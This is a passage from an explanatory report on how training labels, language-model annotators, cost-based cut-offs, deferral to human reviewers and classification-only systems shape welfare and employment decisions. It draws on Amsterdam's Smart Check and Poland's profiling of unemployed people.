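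The gains have been modest so far. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared these methods using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages a model's performance over the classes. Models trained on majority labels averaged 0.765 on the combined test set, and both alternatives averaged 0.774. Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. In Muhumuza and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts that annotators had agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones. Soft labels changed neither figure noticeably, and separate predictions for each annotator lowered accuracy on the disputed posts to 55%.

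Separate predictions did lower the model's confidence in its mistakes. When it was wrong about whether something was hateful or offensive, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. That could matter more to a caseworker than a few points of accuracy, because a wrong answer given with high confidence offers no reason to check it.

The accuracy figures are also biased, because the researchers scored every model against the majority label, so a model that faithfully reproduced the outvoted annotator would score lower. Belay and colleagues, who scored their models the same way, grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained models on each group's labels. Models trained on majority labels came first on only three of their 40 datasets, but some of the majority-label scores are suspiciously low. On a set of Mozambican Portuguese tweets, 66% of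 them neutral, the majority-label model's macro-F1 was 0.265, exactly what a model would get by calling every tweet neutral. Part of the reported advantage of training on group labels may therefore come from comparing them with models that had learned almost nothing.

If an office only wants to know which files people would disagree about, training a model to predict disagreement directly seems to work best. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) used arguments that annotators had labelled with the human values behind them. Models trained to predict disagreement had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.80. Predicting each annotator's answer and then comparing the predictions scored 0.36 at best, below the 0.51 from random guessing. The test involved only four annotators, but a housing office could use the same idea to pick files for a second reader.

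### Asking about a fact and asking about a rule

All these methods combine answers to the same question, so they don't help if the question was wrong. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people label things differently when they know they are judging a violation. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each, they took 2,000 images or short texts and recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

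One group answered factual questions about whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a yes to any of the three as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified the answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item. Since the rule depended only on the three features, the two groups should have found the same number of violations.

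The factual group found more violations under all four rules. On the average item, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and forum comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe's *Study*, a news report from MIT, gives the range as 8 to 20%. Those figures count differences in both directions. After subtracting the items on which the factual group was more lenient, it was still harsher by up to 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The effect was strongest on doubtful items. The groups differed significantly on 38% of all meals, but on 63% of the meals that had divided the factual group.

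The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Telling the factual group that the clothes were for an office or school, with similar hints for the other rules, did not close it. It also made no difference whether the researchers asked about breaking the rule or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after naming the features. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to see the feature itself. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" could harm someone, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question is only a wrong description. They did not test this directly, but it fits the results.

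They then trained some models on the factual labels and others on the rule judgements, and tested both against rule judgements on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations under every rule. To see why, suppose 60% of people call a certain skirt "short", but only 45% say that it breaks a dress code against short skirts. A model trained on the first answers puts such skirts above the halfway mark and reports a violation, while one trained on the second does not. The first model has learned its labels correctly, but those labels don't include the leniency people show when they judge whether a rule was broken. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% random errors to the labels.

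The annotators were online workers applying invented rules, and experienced officials might behave differently. Even so, there is an uncomfortable parallel in welfare, where Rotterdam's "fraud" label included honest mistakes and so likewise turned a factual finding into grounds for suspicion. Labels based on officials' own judgement, like those Amsterdam used for a welfare model, carry the opposite risk, because officials may give some applicants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting rule judgements specifically for training, under conditions that limit such bias, though they accept that this costs much more than reusing old labels.

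### Who annotates and who can object

Readers often cannot find out who produced a set of labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently explained how researchers recruited annotators and how much material was labelled. They often left out the annotators' pay, training, language skills and social background, as well as how researchers resolved disagreements. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

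Pay can affect the labels annotators give. Munir and colleagues describe annotators in poorer countries who guess what the client wants instead of saying what they think, because they risk losing their pay if the client rejects their work. Some women in South Asia annotate in secret, on cheap devices, because their families would object. About 60% of potential workers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, so they can't use most annotation tools, which need a desktop computer. The review collects such findings without measuring how common each problem is. Guessing would be hard to detect afterwards, because if all the workers guessed the client's opinion, their labels would agree closely.

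Hiring people from the groups that a label concerns would help, and Muhumuza and colleagues recommend it for hate speech. They also point out that the targets of abuse would then have to read it all day, so they would make participation voluntary, pay people properly and provide mental health support.

The people a finished system will judge usually never see the labelling guidelines, whereas annotators can at least query them or refuse the work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a collective decision in which those people should have a say in which labels to use, how to collect them and which sources to trust. Munir and colleagues mention two working examples of parts of this approach: Wikibench, a platform where community members discuss disputed labels in threads, and "jury learning", in which a developer chooses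 the make-up of a panel of simulated annotators. Changing the panel altered 14% of one system's decisions about whether comments were toxic.

Welfare applicants have nothing comparable. Brandt could appeal the hold, but she could not challenge the old verdicts behind her score or the instructions the investigators had followed, and no one at the office had the job of reviewing them.

### Language models as annotators

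Language models do a growing share of labelling because they are fast and cheap. Whether one can replace a person depends heavily on the task. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a simple check, which takes several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth on panels of the standard size, with a margin for chance. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

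Models do well when the text states the answer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details about annotation from research papers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.61 between the model and the final human labels and 0.59 between the human annotators.

On more subjective questions, models with similar scores can make different kinds of errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition of sexism as their annotators. It scored 0.80 on the combined test set, while a smaller model trained on the annotators' labels scored 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, whereas the smaller model missed implied sexism. A moderator who compared only their scores would not know that GPT-5.6 Terra is harder on religious commenters or that the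 smaller model lets more abuse of women through.

Models also match some people better than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models with annotators from ten demographic groups on four datasets. On three of the datasets, the models' judgements were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On the fourth, the closest group varied from model to model. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the replacement test while disagreeing with a small group, because the human label it replaces comes from the whole pool. They suggest running the test within each group as well.

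Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They argue that a model can estimate a group's average opinion better than an individual human annotator can, even one who belongs to the group, because one person's answer varies more around that average than a model's does. This supports using models to estimate opinion, but it does not give them the standing to decide what the rule should be. Amin and colleagues do not claim that models have lived experience.

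Another approach is to take a majority vote among several models. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses eleven, on the grounds that simple voting works well for medium-sized panels of good annotators. But models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes, so agreement among eleven of them may be far weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement among eleven independent people.

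People increasingly check labels that a model has proposed. Munir and colleagues report that these workers can only check samples when there are millions of labels, and that they tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. The same problem arises when an agency reuses its caseworkers' approvals and overrides as labels, since the caseworkers saw the system's answer first.

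Human labels are therefore most useful when people give them before seeing the model's. An office does not need many, since Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items, with at least three human labels each, were often enough to tell whether a model could replace an annotator. People would still have to write the guideline, decide who belongs on the panel and settle the cases its members disagree on.

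## Cut-offs and the choice of cases that reach a person

A model trained on labelled cases gives each new case a score, and somebody has to decide which scores send a case to an official. At Brandt's housing office, the manager set the cut-off at 0.15. The cut-off also determines how many honest households the office will delay for each one it finds with undeclared income.

### A cut-off based on costs

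Suppose the score p is a correct estimate of the probability that an application contains undeclared income. If the office flags the application, there is a chance of 1 − p that it holds an honest household's money, at a cost of C(FP). If it doesn't, there is a chance of p that it misses undeclared income, at a cost of C(FN). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN)

which rearranges to

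p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out this rule and notes that the costs need not be monetary. Only the ratio between them matters. Under the rule, it can be better to act on a suspicion that is probably wrong, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The formula can also be used to work out how harmful a cut-off assumes one error is relative to the other. A cut-off of 0.15 makes sense only if a missed household is 5.7 times as bad as a wrong hold (0.85 / 0.15), because right at the cut-off there are 5.7 honest applications for each one with undeclared income. The auditors' table gave 9.5 wrong holds for each missed household because it counted all the errors, not just those at the cut-off.

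The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If they do have a cost, C(FP) is the extra cost of flagging an honest application rather than passing it, and C(FN) is the extra cost of missing undeclared income rather than catching it. These differences are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a well-known German credit dataset whose cost table assigns a cost to turning away a good customer but none to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

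A single cut-off also treats a wrong hold as equally harmful to everyone, when seven weeks without a subsidy might use up one household's savings and force another out of its flat. Developers often assume, even more crudely, that both kinds of error are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that judging a system by its accuracy makes this assumption. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

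### A cut-off based on staff numbers

The manager at the housing office chose 0.15 without doing this calculation, only because it produced about 135 flags a month, as many as the investigators could handle. If half the investigators left and the manager raised the cut-off to 0.30, the office would be acting as if a missed household were only 2.3 times as bad as a wrong hold, although nothing would have changed for the households. Brandt, whose score was 0.22, would have received her money on time under the higher cut-off.

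Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that an office can make independently of each other from those that share a fixed quota. Under a quota, an applicant's outcome depends partly on who else applied that month. Rotterdam's welfare model worked this way, since the city referred the top tenth of its ranking regardless of score.

Staffing limits how many applications an office can investigate, but the office can still compare that number with how many the cost-based cut-off would flag. If the office investigates 135 applications and the cut-off would flag only 60, the other 75 investigations do more harm than good, and the office has too many investigators. If the cut-off would flag 300, the office has an argument for hiring more.

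Scarcity can also widen the relative gap between groups. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) used shelter data from a large North American city to model a rule that offers housing to families before single adults. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get a place. This is a gap of about one percentage point to a policy-maker, but to someone waiting for a home it means that refugee claimants have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, a split the researchers chose arbitrarily, would halve that advantage to 13%. They also prove that under strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can become arbitrarily large as places run out. The same arithmetic applies when a ranking is used to select people for investigation instead of housing.

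### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. Until then, a caseworker had read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

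Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model's 15 inputs, which included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

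The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the scores were true probabilities, this cut-off would imply that a wrong investigation is 1.27 times as bad as a missed one (0.56 / 0.44). That seems reasonable for a city that wanted to stop bothering honest applicants, but it turned out that the scores could not be read as probabilities.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but went ahead with the model.

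### Four ways to compare groups

Amsterdam also had to decide what counted as the model treating groups equally. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the model's first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
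| False positive rate (wrong flags as a share of applicants not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false positive share is the share of applicants flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. It is 13.7% for Dutch applicants (0.346 × 0.396) and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants (0.530 × 0.333). The city chose to equalise this measure to spread the burden of wrong investigations evenly. The share of flags that are wrong was higher for Dutch applicants, but the city rejected that measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

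The city's choice has a weakness, because equal false positive shares can still leave applicants who are not worth investigating more likely to be wrongly flagged in one group than in the other. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who were not worth investigating, which was 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group. These shares are far too low for ordinary applications, so the figures cannot describe the city's normal intake. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, such applicants would have had a 28% chance of a wrong flag in the Dutch group and a 37% chance in the non-Dutch group. In ordinary intake, most people in every group are not worth investigating, so the two measures would be nearly equal.

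When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can give both groups the same share of flags that are wrong, the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this when it writes that reducing one kind of gap will always increase another, because a model that separates good applications from bad ones more accurately can narrow several gaps at once. Three of the four measures treat the investigators' verdicts as the truth, so if investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the comparison would not show it.

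### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

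To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for the remaining applications. This weakened the link between suspicion and any input correlated with a non-Western nationality. On the test data, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal.

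Other gaps widened. The share of wrong flags now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate differed more between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities overall did not guarantee balance for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and according to Lighthouse Reports, the model's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

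The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. There, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. I can't fully reconcile the two accounts. Lighthouse Reports worked from totals that the city calculated for it, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The model also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no parallel process to compare it with.

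"Inconclusive" is a plausible description of the evidence on bias, at least. If the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications and half of those flags were wrong, a 22% gap could mean that it wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping a trial on real applicants was defensible given the results, but the caseworkers had also failed to meet the standard applied to the model.

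### When the base rate changes

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low for live applications, because the model's training data had a much higher proportion of suspicious cases. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

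new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of live applications are. The odds that a case is worth investigating are then 1 (50 / 50) among the training cases and 0.075 (7 / 93) among live applications. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of about 9%.

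Under these assumptions, an application at the cut-off would have a 9% chance of being worth investigating, instead of 56%. To keep that chance at 56%, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94. By leaving the cut-off at 0.56, the city would in effect have treated a missed case as about ten times as bad as a wrong investigation, when it had previously treated it as slightly less bad.

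This calculation is only an illustration. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true rate. The formula also assumes that the proportions of good and bad applications changed but that each kind looked the same as before. In Amsterdam the training cases had already attracted an investigation, so even the innocent ones probably looked more suspicious than an ordinary application. The flags in the pilot were right about as often as the caseworkers', which suggests the actual drop was much smaller.

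Any office that trains a model on past investigations should still expect some shift in this direction. Rotterdam's training data had a similar imbalance, but it could not affect who was in the top tenth there, because the adjustment lowers all the scores without changing their order.

### Two cut-offs with a person in between

With one cut-off, officials review the cases that look worst. They can instead review the cases whose classification is least certain, while the software decides the rest. Machine learning researchers call this the reject option, because the software leaves some cases unclassified.

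If wrongly paying or wrongly holding a payment costs the housing office €500, and p is the probability that paying is wrong, then paying automatically has an expected cost of p × €500 and holding automatically has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €500. If a caseworker's review costs €100 and is always correct, it costs less than either automatic decision when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Sending only these files to the caseworker follows Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that, for two classes, the cut-offs are c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

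Brandt's score of 0.22 is just inside the band, so a caseworker would have to examine her file. If the office decided that a wrong hold costs €1,000, the upper cut-off would rise to 0.9, while the lower one would stay at 0.2. More expensive reviews would narrow the band. If both kinds of error cost the same, the band would disappear once a review cost half as much as an error.

Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities, at least near the cut-offs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in any real office. After a shift like Amsterdam's, the software could decide cases with high confidence when they should fall between the cut-offs and go to a person.

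An office could instead set a maximum error rate for the cases it handles automatically and use expert checks to find out how many it can safely release. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops rules of this kind for answers from AI systems and derives a lower limit on the human effort required. Even in a simple case, an office that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its automatic decisions are wrong would have to check about 300 of them at random and find no errors.

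The best evidence that sorting by score can work in practice comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists usually read every scan. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised 105,915 women, software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Their workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not rise significantly.

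The trial also followed up cancers that appeared between screenings, which give some indication of what the readers had missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of these with the software, though the difference was not statistically significant. The software also helped radiologists read the scans, so the difference can't be attributed to the sorting alone. Every scan still reached at least one radiologist, which is important for an office that wants to copy the trial.

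### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every review as equally reliable, but caseworkers are better at some files than others. Learning to defer adds an estimate of the reviewer's errors. In its simplest form, it sends a case to a person if that person is more likely to be right about it than the model. Here both rules are applied to three invented files, with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 for Chow's rule.

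| File | Chance the model is right | Chance the caseworker is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tax records conflict | 60% | 85% | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Complicated accounts of a self-employed applicant | 60% | 55% | Caseworker | Model |
| Payslip late because of the employer | 90% | 95% | Model | Caseworker |

The second file shows why the reviewer's errors matter. The model is unsure, but so is the caseworker, and passing on the file makes a correct decision less likely. With the third file, the model is confident but the caseworker knows how hotel payroll offices work. (A fuller version of the rule would subtract the cost of the caseworker's time, which might not be worth spending for five points.)

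To estimate the third column, an office needs cases for which it has both the caseworker's decision and the right answer. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that collecting so many expert labels is often impractical and too expensive. Much of the earlier work also assumes that the same expert reviews cases during the system's training and afterwards. In an office with high turnover, the system could be sending files to people based on their predecessors' records. The paper proposes inferring a new expert's likely answers from a small set of examples.

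Deferral also gives the whole decision to either the model or the expert. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows the limits of this when each has only part of the information. Even a rule that always picked whichever was right would fail on cases where both were wrong. Brandt's caseworker might know that payroll offices are slow, while the model has the tax figures. Asking the caseworker for that one fact and using it in the prediction could be better than choosing between them.

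*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When that estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to follow it. They were too confident in their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Between those two values, people did better than the model. At a probability of 0.5, where the model alone would do no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

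The best policy was therefore to automate both ends and send the middle to people. The researchers predicted that this would get 75.1% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 67.3% for people alone. They tested five policies on new participants, and all the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. But when they repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, far fewer statements went to people and the gain over full automation was negligible.

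Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no benefit from choosing between the human and the AI answer according to confidence, even with a small model, GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3% on questions that covered specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify these cases because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the questions where the model was least confident, unaided people got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%.

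These participants were online workers, many answering questions far outside their expertise, and a caseworker should do better on a housing file. The finding still undermines a common argument for sending uncertain cases to people, because a low-confidence score may only mean that the case is hard for people too.

### What reviewers no longer see

The choice of cases also limits what an office can learn about its own mistakes. If people review only flagged files, the office can calculate the share of flags that are wrong and Amsterdam's false positive share, which requires only the number of wrong flags and the total number of applicants. It cannot calculate the false negative rate or, strictly speaking, the false positive rate, because both require knowing the correct result for files that nobody checked. The monthly table could therefore look excellent even if the system missed half of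 all undeclared income.

With two cut-offs, the office misses errors at both ends. At the lower end, it wrongly pays some households and never finds out. At the upper end, it holds the payments of some honest households without a caseworker looking at the file, and learns of the mistake only if the household appeals. Human review was supposed to catch these confident errors, but a rule based on the model's own confidence keeps them from reaching a caseworker.

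Selection also changes what reviewers think is normal. At the housing office, about 5% of all applications contain undeclared income, but about 30% of flagged ones do. A caseworker who sees only flagged applications could easily come to believe that nearly a third of applicants cheat. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 65% of all statements were true, compared with 57% of those in one of the pools sent to participants. The researchers told participants the 57% figure and allowed for its effect on participants' judgements. An office that estimates its caseworkers' accuracy from ordinary files and then sends them only difficult ones should not expect the same accuracy.

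Amsterdam kept a partial safeguard. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation. Unflagged applications went to an income support employee, who could still refer them for investigation. That employee could therefore notice something the model had missed, but would be reading a file that the software had already labelled as not worth investigating. To find out how often that label was wrong, staff would have to check a random sample of unflagged files without knowing the label.

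## Systems that only classify and leave the decision to an official

A classification-only system sorts people into classes and formally leaves the decision to an official. Amsterdam's model, for example, labelled each application, and an employee decided what to do next.

The Polish government argued for such a system in 2014. Until then, job centre staff had decided for themselves what help to give each unemployed person. The law gave priority to people in a particularly difficult situation, but most of the unemployed fell into that category, so it hardly narrowed the choice. Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, later noted that in practice the choice depended largely on local conditions. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics also accused job centres of favouring more skilled applicants. With a national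 questionnaire, everyone would answer the same questions and have their answers scored in the same way. The official would still meet the person and could correct a result that made no sense.

The promises of consistent treatment and official discretion conflict. Treatment becomes more consistent only if officials usually accept the system's classification, but their discretion means little unless they sometimes reject it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* finds this contradiction in the labour ministry's plans. Supporters can reply that officials should follow the classification in ordinary cases and depart from it in unusual ones. If so, departures should depend on a person's circumstances, not on which job centre they went to.

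### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre had to assign each unemployed person to one of three "profiles of assistance". The shares in the table come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

| Profile | Intended for | Access to help | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work soon | Mainly job placement, with other help in justified cases | 2% |
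| II | People in the middle | Most programmes, including training, subsidised jobs and grants to start a business | 65% |
| III | People furthest from a job | No regular programmes, only special ones that job centres seldom ran | 33% |

The one advantage of profile III was that people in it did not have to look for work to keep the free health insurance that Poland gives to those registered as unemployed. This suited people who had registered only for the insurance, but those who wanted a training course could not get one.

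The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in the first eight from registration data such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. An official asked the person the other sixteen, let them answer freely, and chose the closest option from a fixed list. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant the person was supposedly harder to employ. Twelve questions measured "distance from the labour market", eleven measured "readiness" to work, and one counted towards both. The software added up the points for these two variables, applied coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a simpler final step, in which a single total above 22 points led to profile II and above 59 to profile III.

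Many of the scores reflected a view of how an unemployed person ought to behave. Someone who had registered mainly to get job offers received no points for that answer, while someone who wanted health insurance received 4 and someone who wanted a pre-retirement benefit received 8. People who believed it was the job centre's task to find them work received 7 points. Women received 1 point for their sex. Another question asked what people would do to improve their chances, and the options included working without a contract. The Labour Code forbids this, but the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "nothing" as a sign of a good attitude.

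A hypothetical 52-year-old woman in a remote village left school early and has been out of work for over two years. Under the simpler version of the formula, these circumstances alone give her 25 points (1 for sex, 5 for age, 5 for the village, 8 for education and 6 for time out of work), which puts her in profile II before anyone asks about her motivation. Her other answers bring her to 57. When asked why she registered, she says she wants a job and also needs health insurance, but the form accepts only one main reason. She stays at 57 points and can apply for training if the official ticks the job, but has 61 points and can't apply if the official ticks insurance. The official's choice between these reasons affects her future more than the approval that follows.

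### A formula fitted to a quota

Polish law required a profile that suited the person's needs, but the ministry fitted the formula to a quota. An internal report from 2013 set a target of 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Ministry and job centre staff had agreed on the first version of the scores in discussion, without analysing who found work. A statistician then used data from a pilot in 24 job centres to adjust the formula so that the distribution came as close as possible to that split.

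The ministry later changed the target to 15-70-15 without telling parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, a group numbering in the hundreds of thousands.

The quota was a response to a shortage of money. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on a programme, although about 90% belonged to a priority group. Putting 60% of people in profile II reduced the number who could ask for most kinds of help, without the government having to announce a cut.

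A quota can be reasonable when places are scarce. The manager at Brandt's housing office also set the cut-off to match the number of investigators. But in Poland, the profiles were presented as descriptions of people. An official who saw "profile III" would naturally assume that the person was too far from a job to benefit from ordinary help, when the boundary depended on how many people the ministry wanted on each side of it. An official cannot correct a wrong class without knowing what would make it right, and the formula did not define that.

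The results also missed the quota. According to HIIG's figures, profile III held 33% of people, more than twice the intended 15%, and profile I was nearly empty. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) likewise estimates that about a third of unemployed people were formally excluded from most programmes.

### Overrides and quiet changes to the inputs

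Officials had to enter a detailed justification in the file if they changed the profile, but not if they accepted it. The handbook discussed changes only for cases where the official thought the person had answered dishonestly. Officials changed 0.58% of profiles in the first years, and later research still found a rate below 4%.

Agreement with the software is unlikely to be the only reason Polish officials rarely overrode it. In a ministry survey of all job centres, almost 45% of respondents said profiling did not help them direct support better, while about 35% found it useful. AlgorithmWatch reports that 80% wanted the system changed, and attributes the low override rate mainly to lack of time and fear of supervisors.

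The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected figures from 35 job centres in 2015. In some, staff changed profiles fairly often on their own initiative. In others, they almost never did, or did so only at a person's written request. Even job centres with similar caseloads differed considerably. The sample covers only about a tenth of the country's job centres, but it suggests that a person's chance of a correction depended heavily on where they lived, and not only on their circumstances, a difference the reform was supposed to end.

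Some officials who disliked the likely result avoided the justification by choosing answers that would produce a different result. HIIG also describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. An official who wanted the woman in the example to get her training course would tick "job" as her reason for registering, and her case would then count in the statistics as an accepted recommendation.

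The override rate therefore understates how much discretion officials used. Some of these changes must have been humane corrections of a crude formula, but an official could also move someone into profile III in the same way, and nobody reading the file would know.

One man in Poznań complained that an adviser had fitted his answers to the options on the screen. He refused to go on, and wrote that the profile was not his because the answers were the adviser's. The authorities ended his unemployed status. A court examined a printout of the questionnaire and a recording of the interview, found that he had persistently refused to answer, and upheld the decision in 2015 for that reason. Without the recording, the court would have struggled to tell whether the answers were his or the adviser's.

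### Is a class a decision?

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal because people had no separate right to appeal against their profile, and because a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, determined which personal data the job centres used. In June 2018, the five judges unanimously rejected the complaint about appeals and accepted the one about the regulation (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018).

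On appeals, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny reasoned that a profile did not finally settle anyone's rights, because it ruled out some kinds of help but did not guarantee any. It was a step towards a later decision, such as the refusal of a grant, and the person could dispute the profile when appealing against that refusal. The judges also gave weight to speed and cost, since a separate appeal for every profile would have added delay and expense.

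They could point to a case where this had worked. A woman applied for a grant to continue her education, and the authorities refused because a job centre had put her in profile III four months earlier. In 2016 a court in Poznań overturned the refusal. It held that profiling must not consist of mechanically applying a computer system, and ordered a full assessment of her needs.

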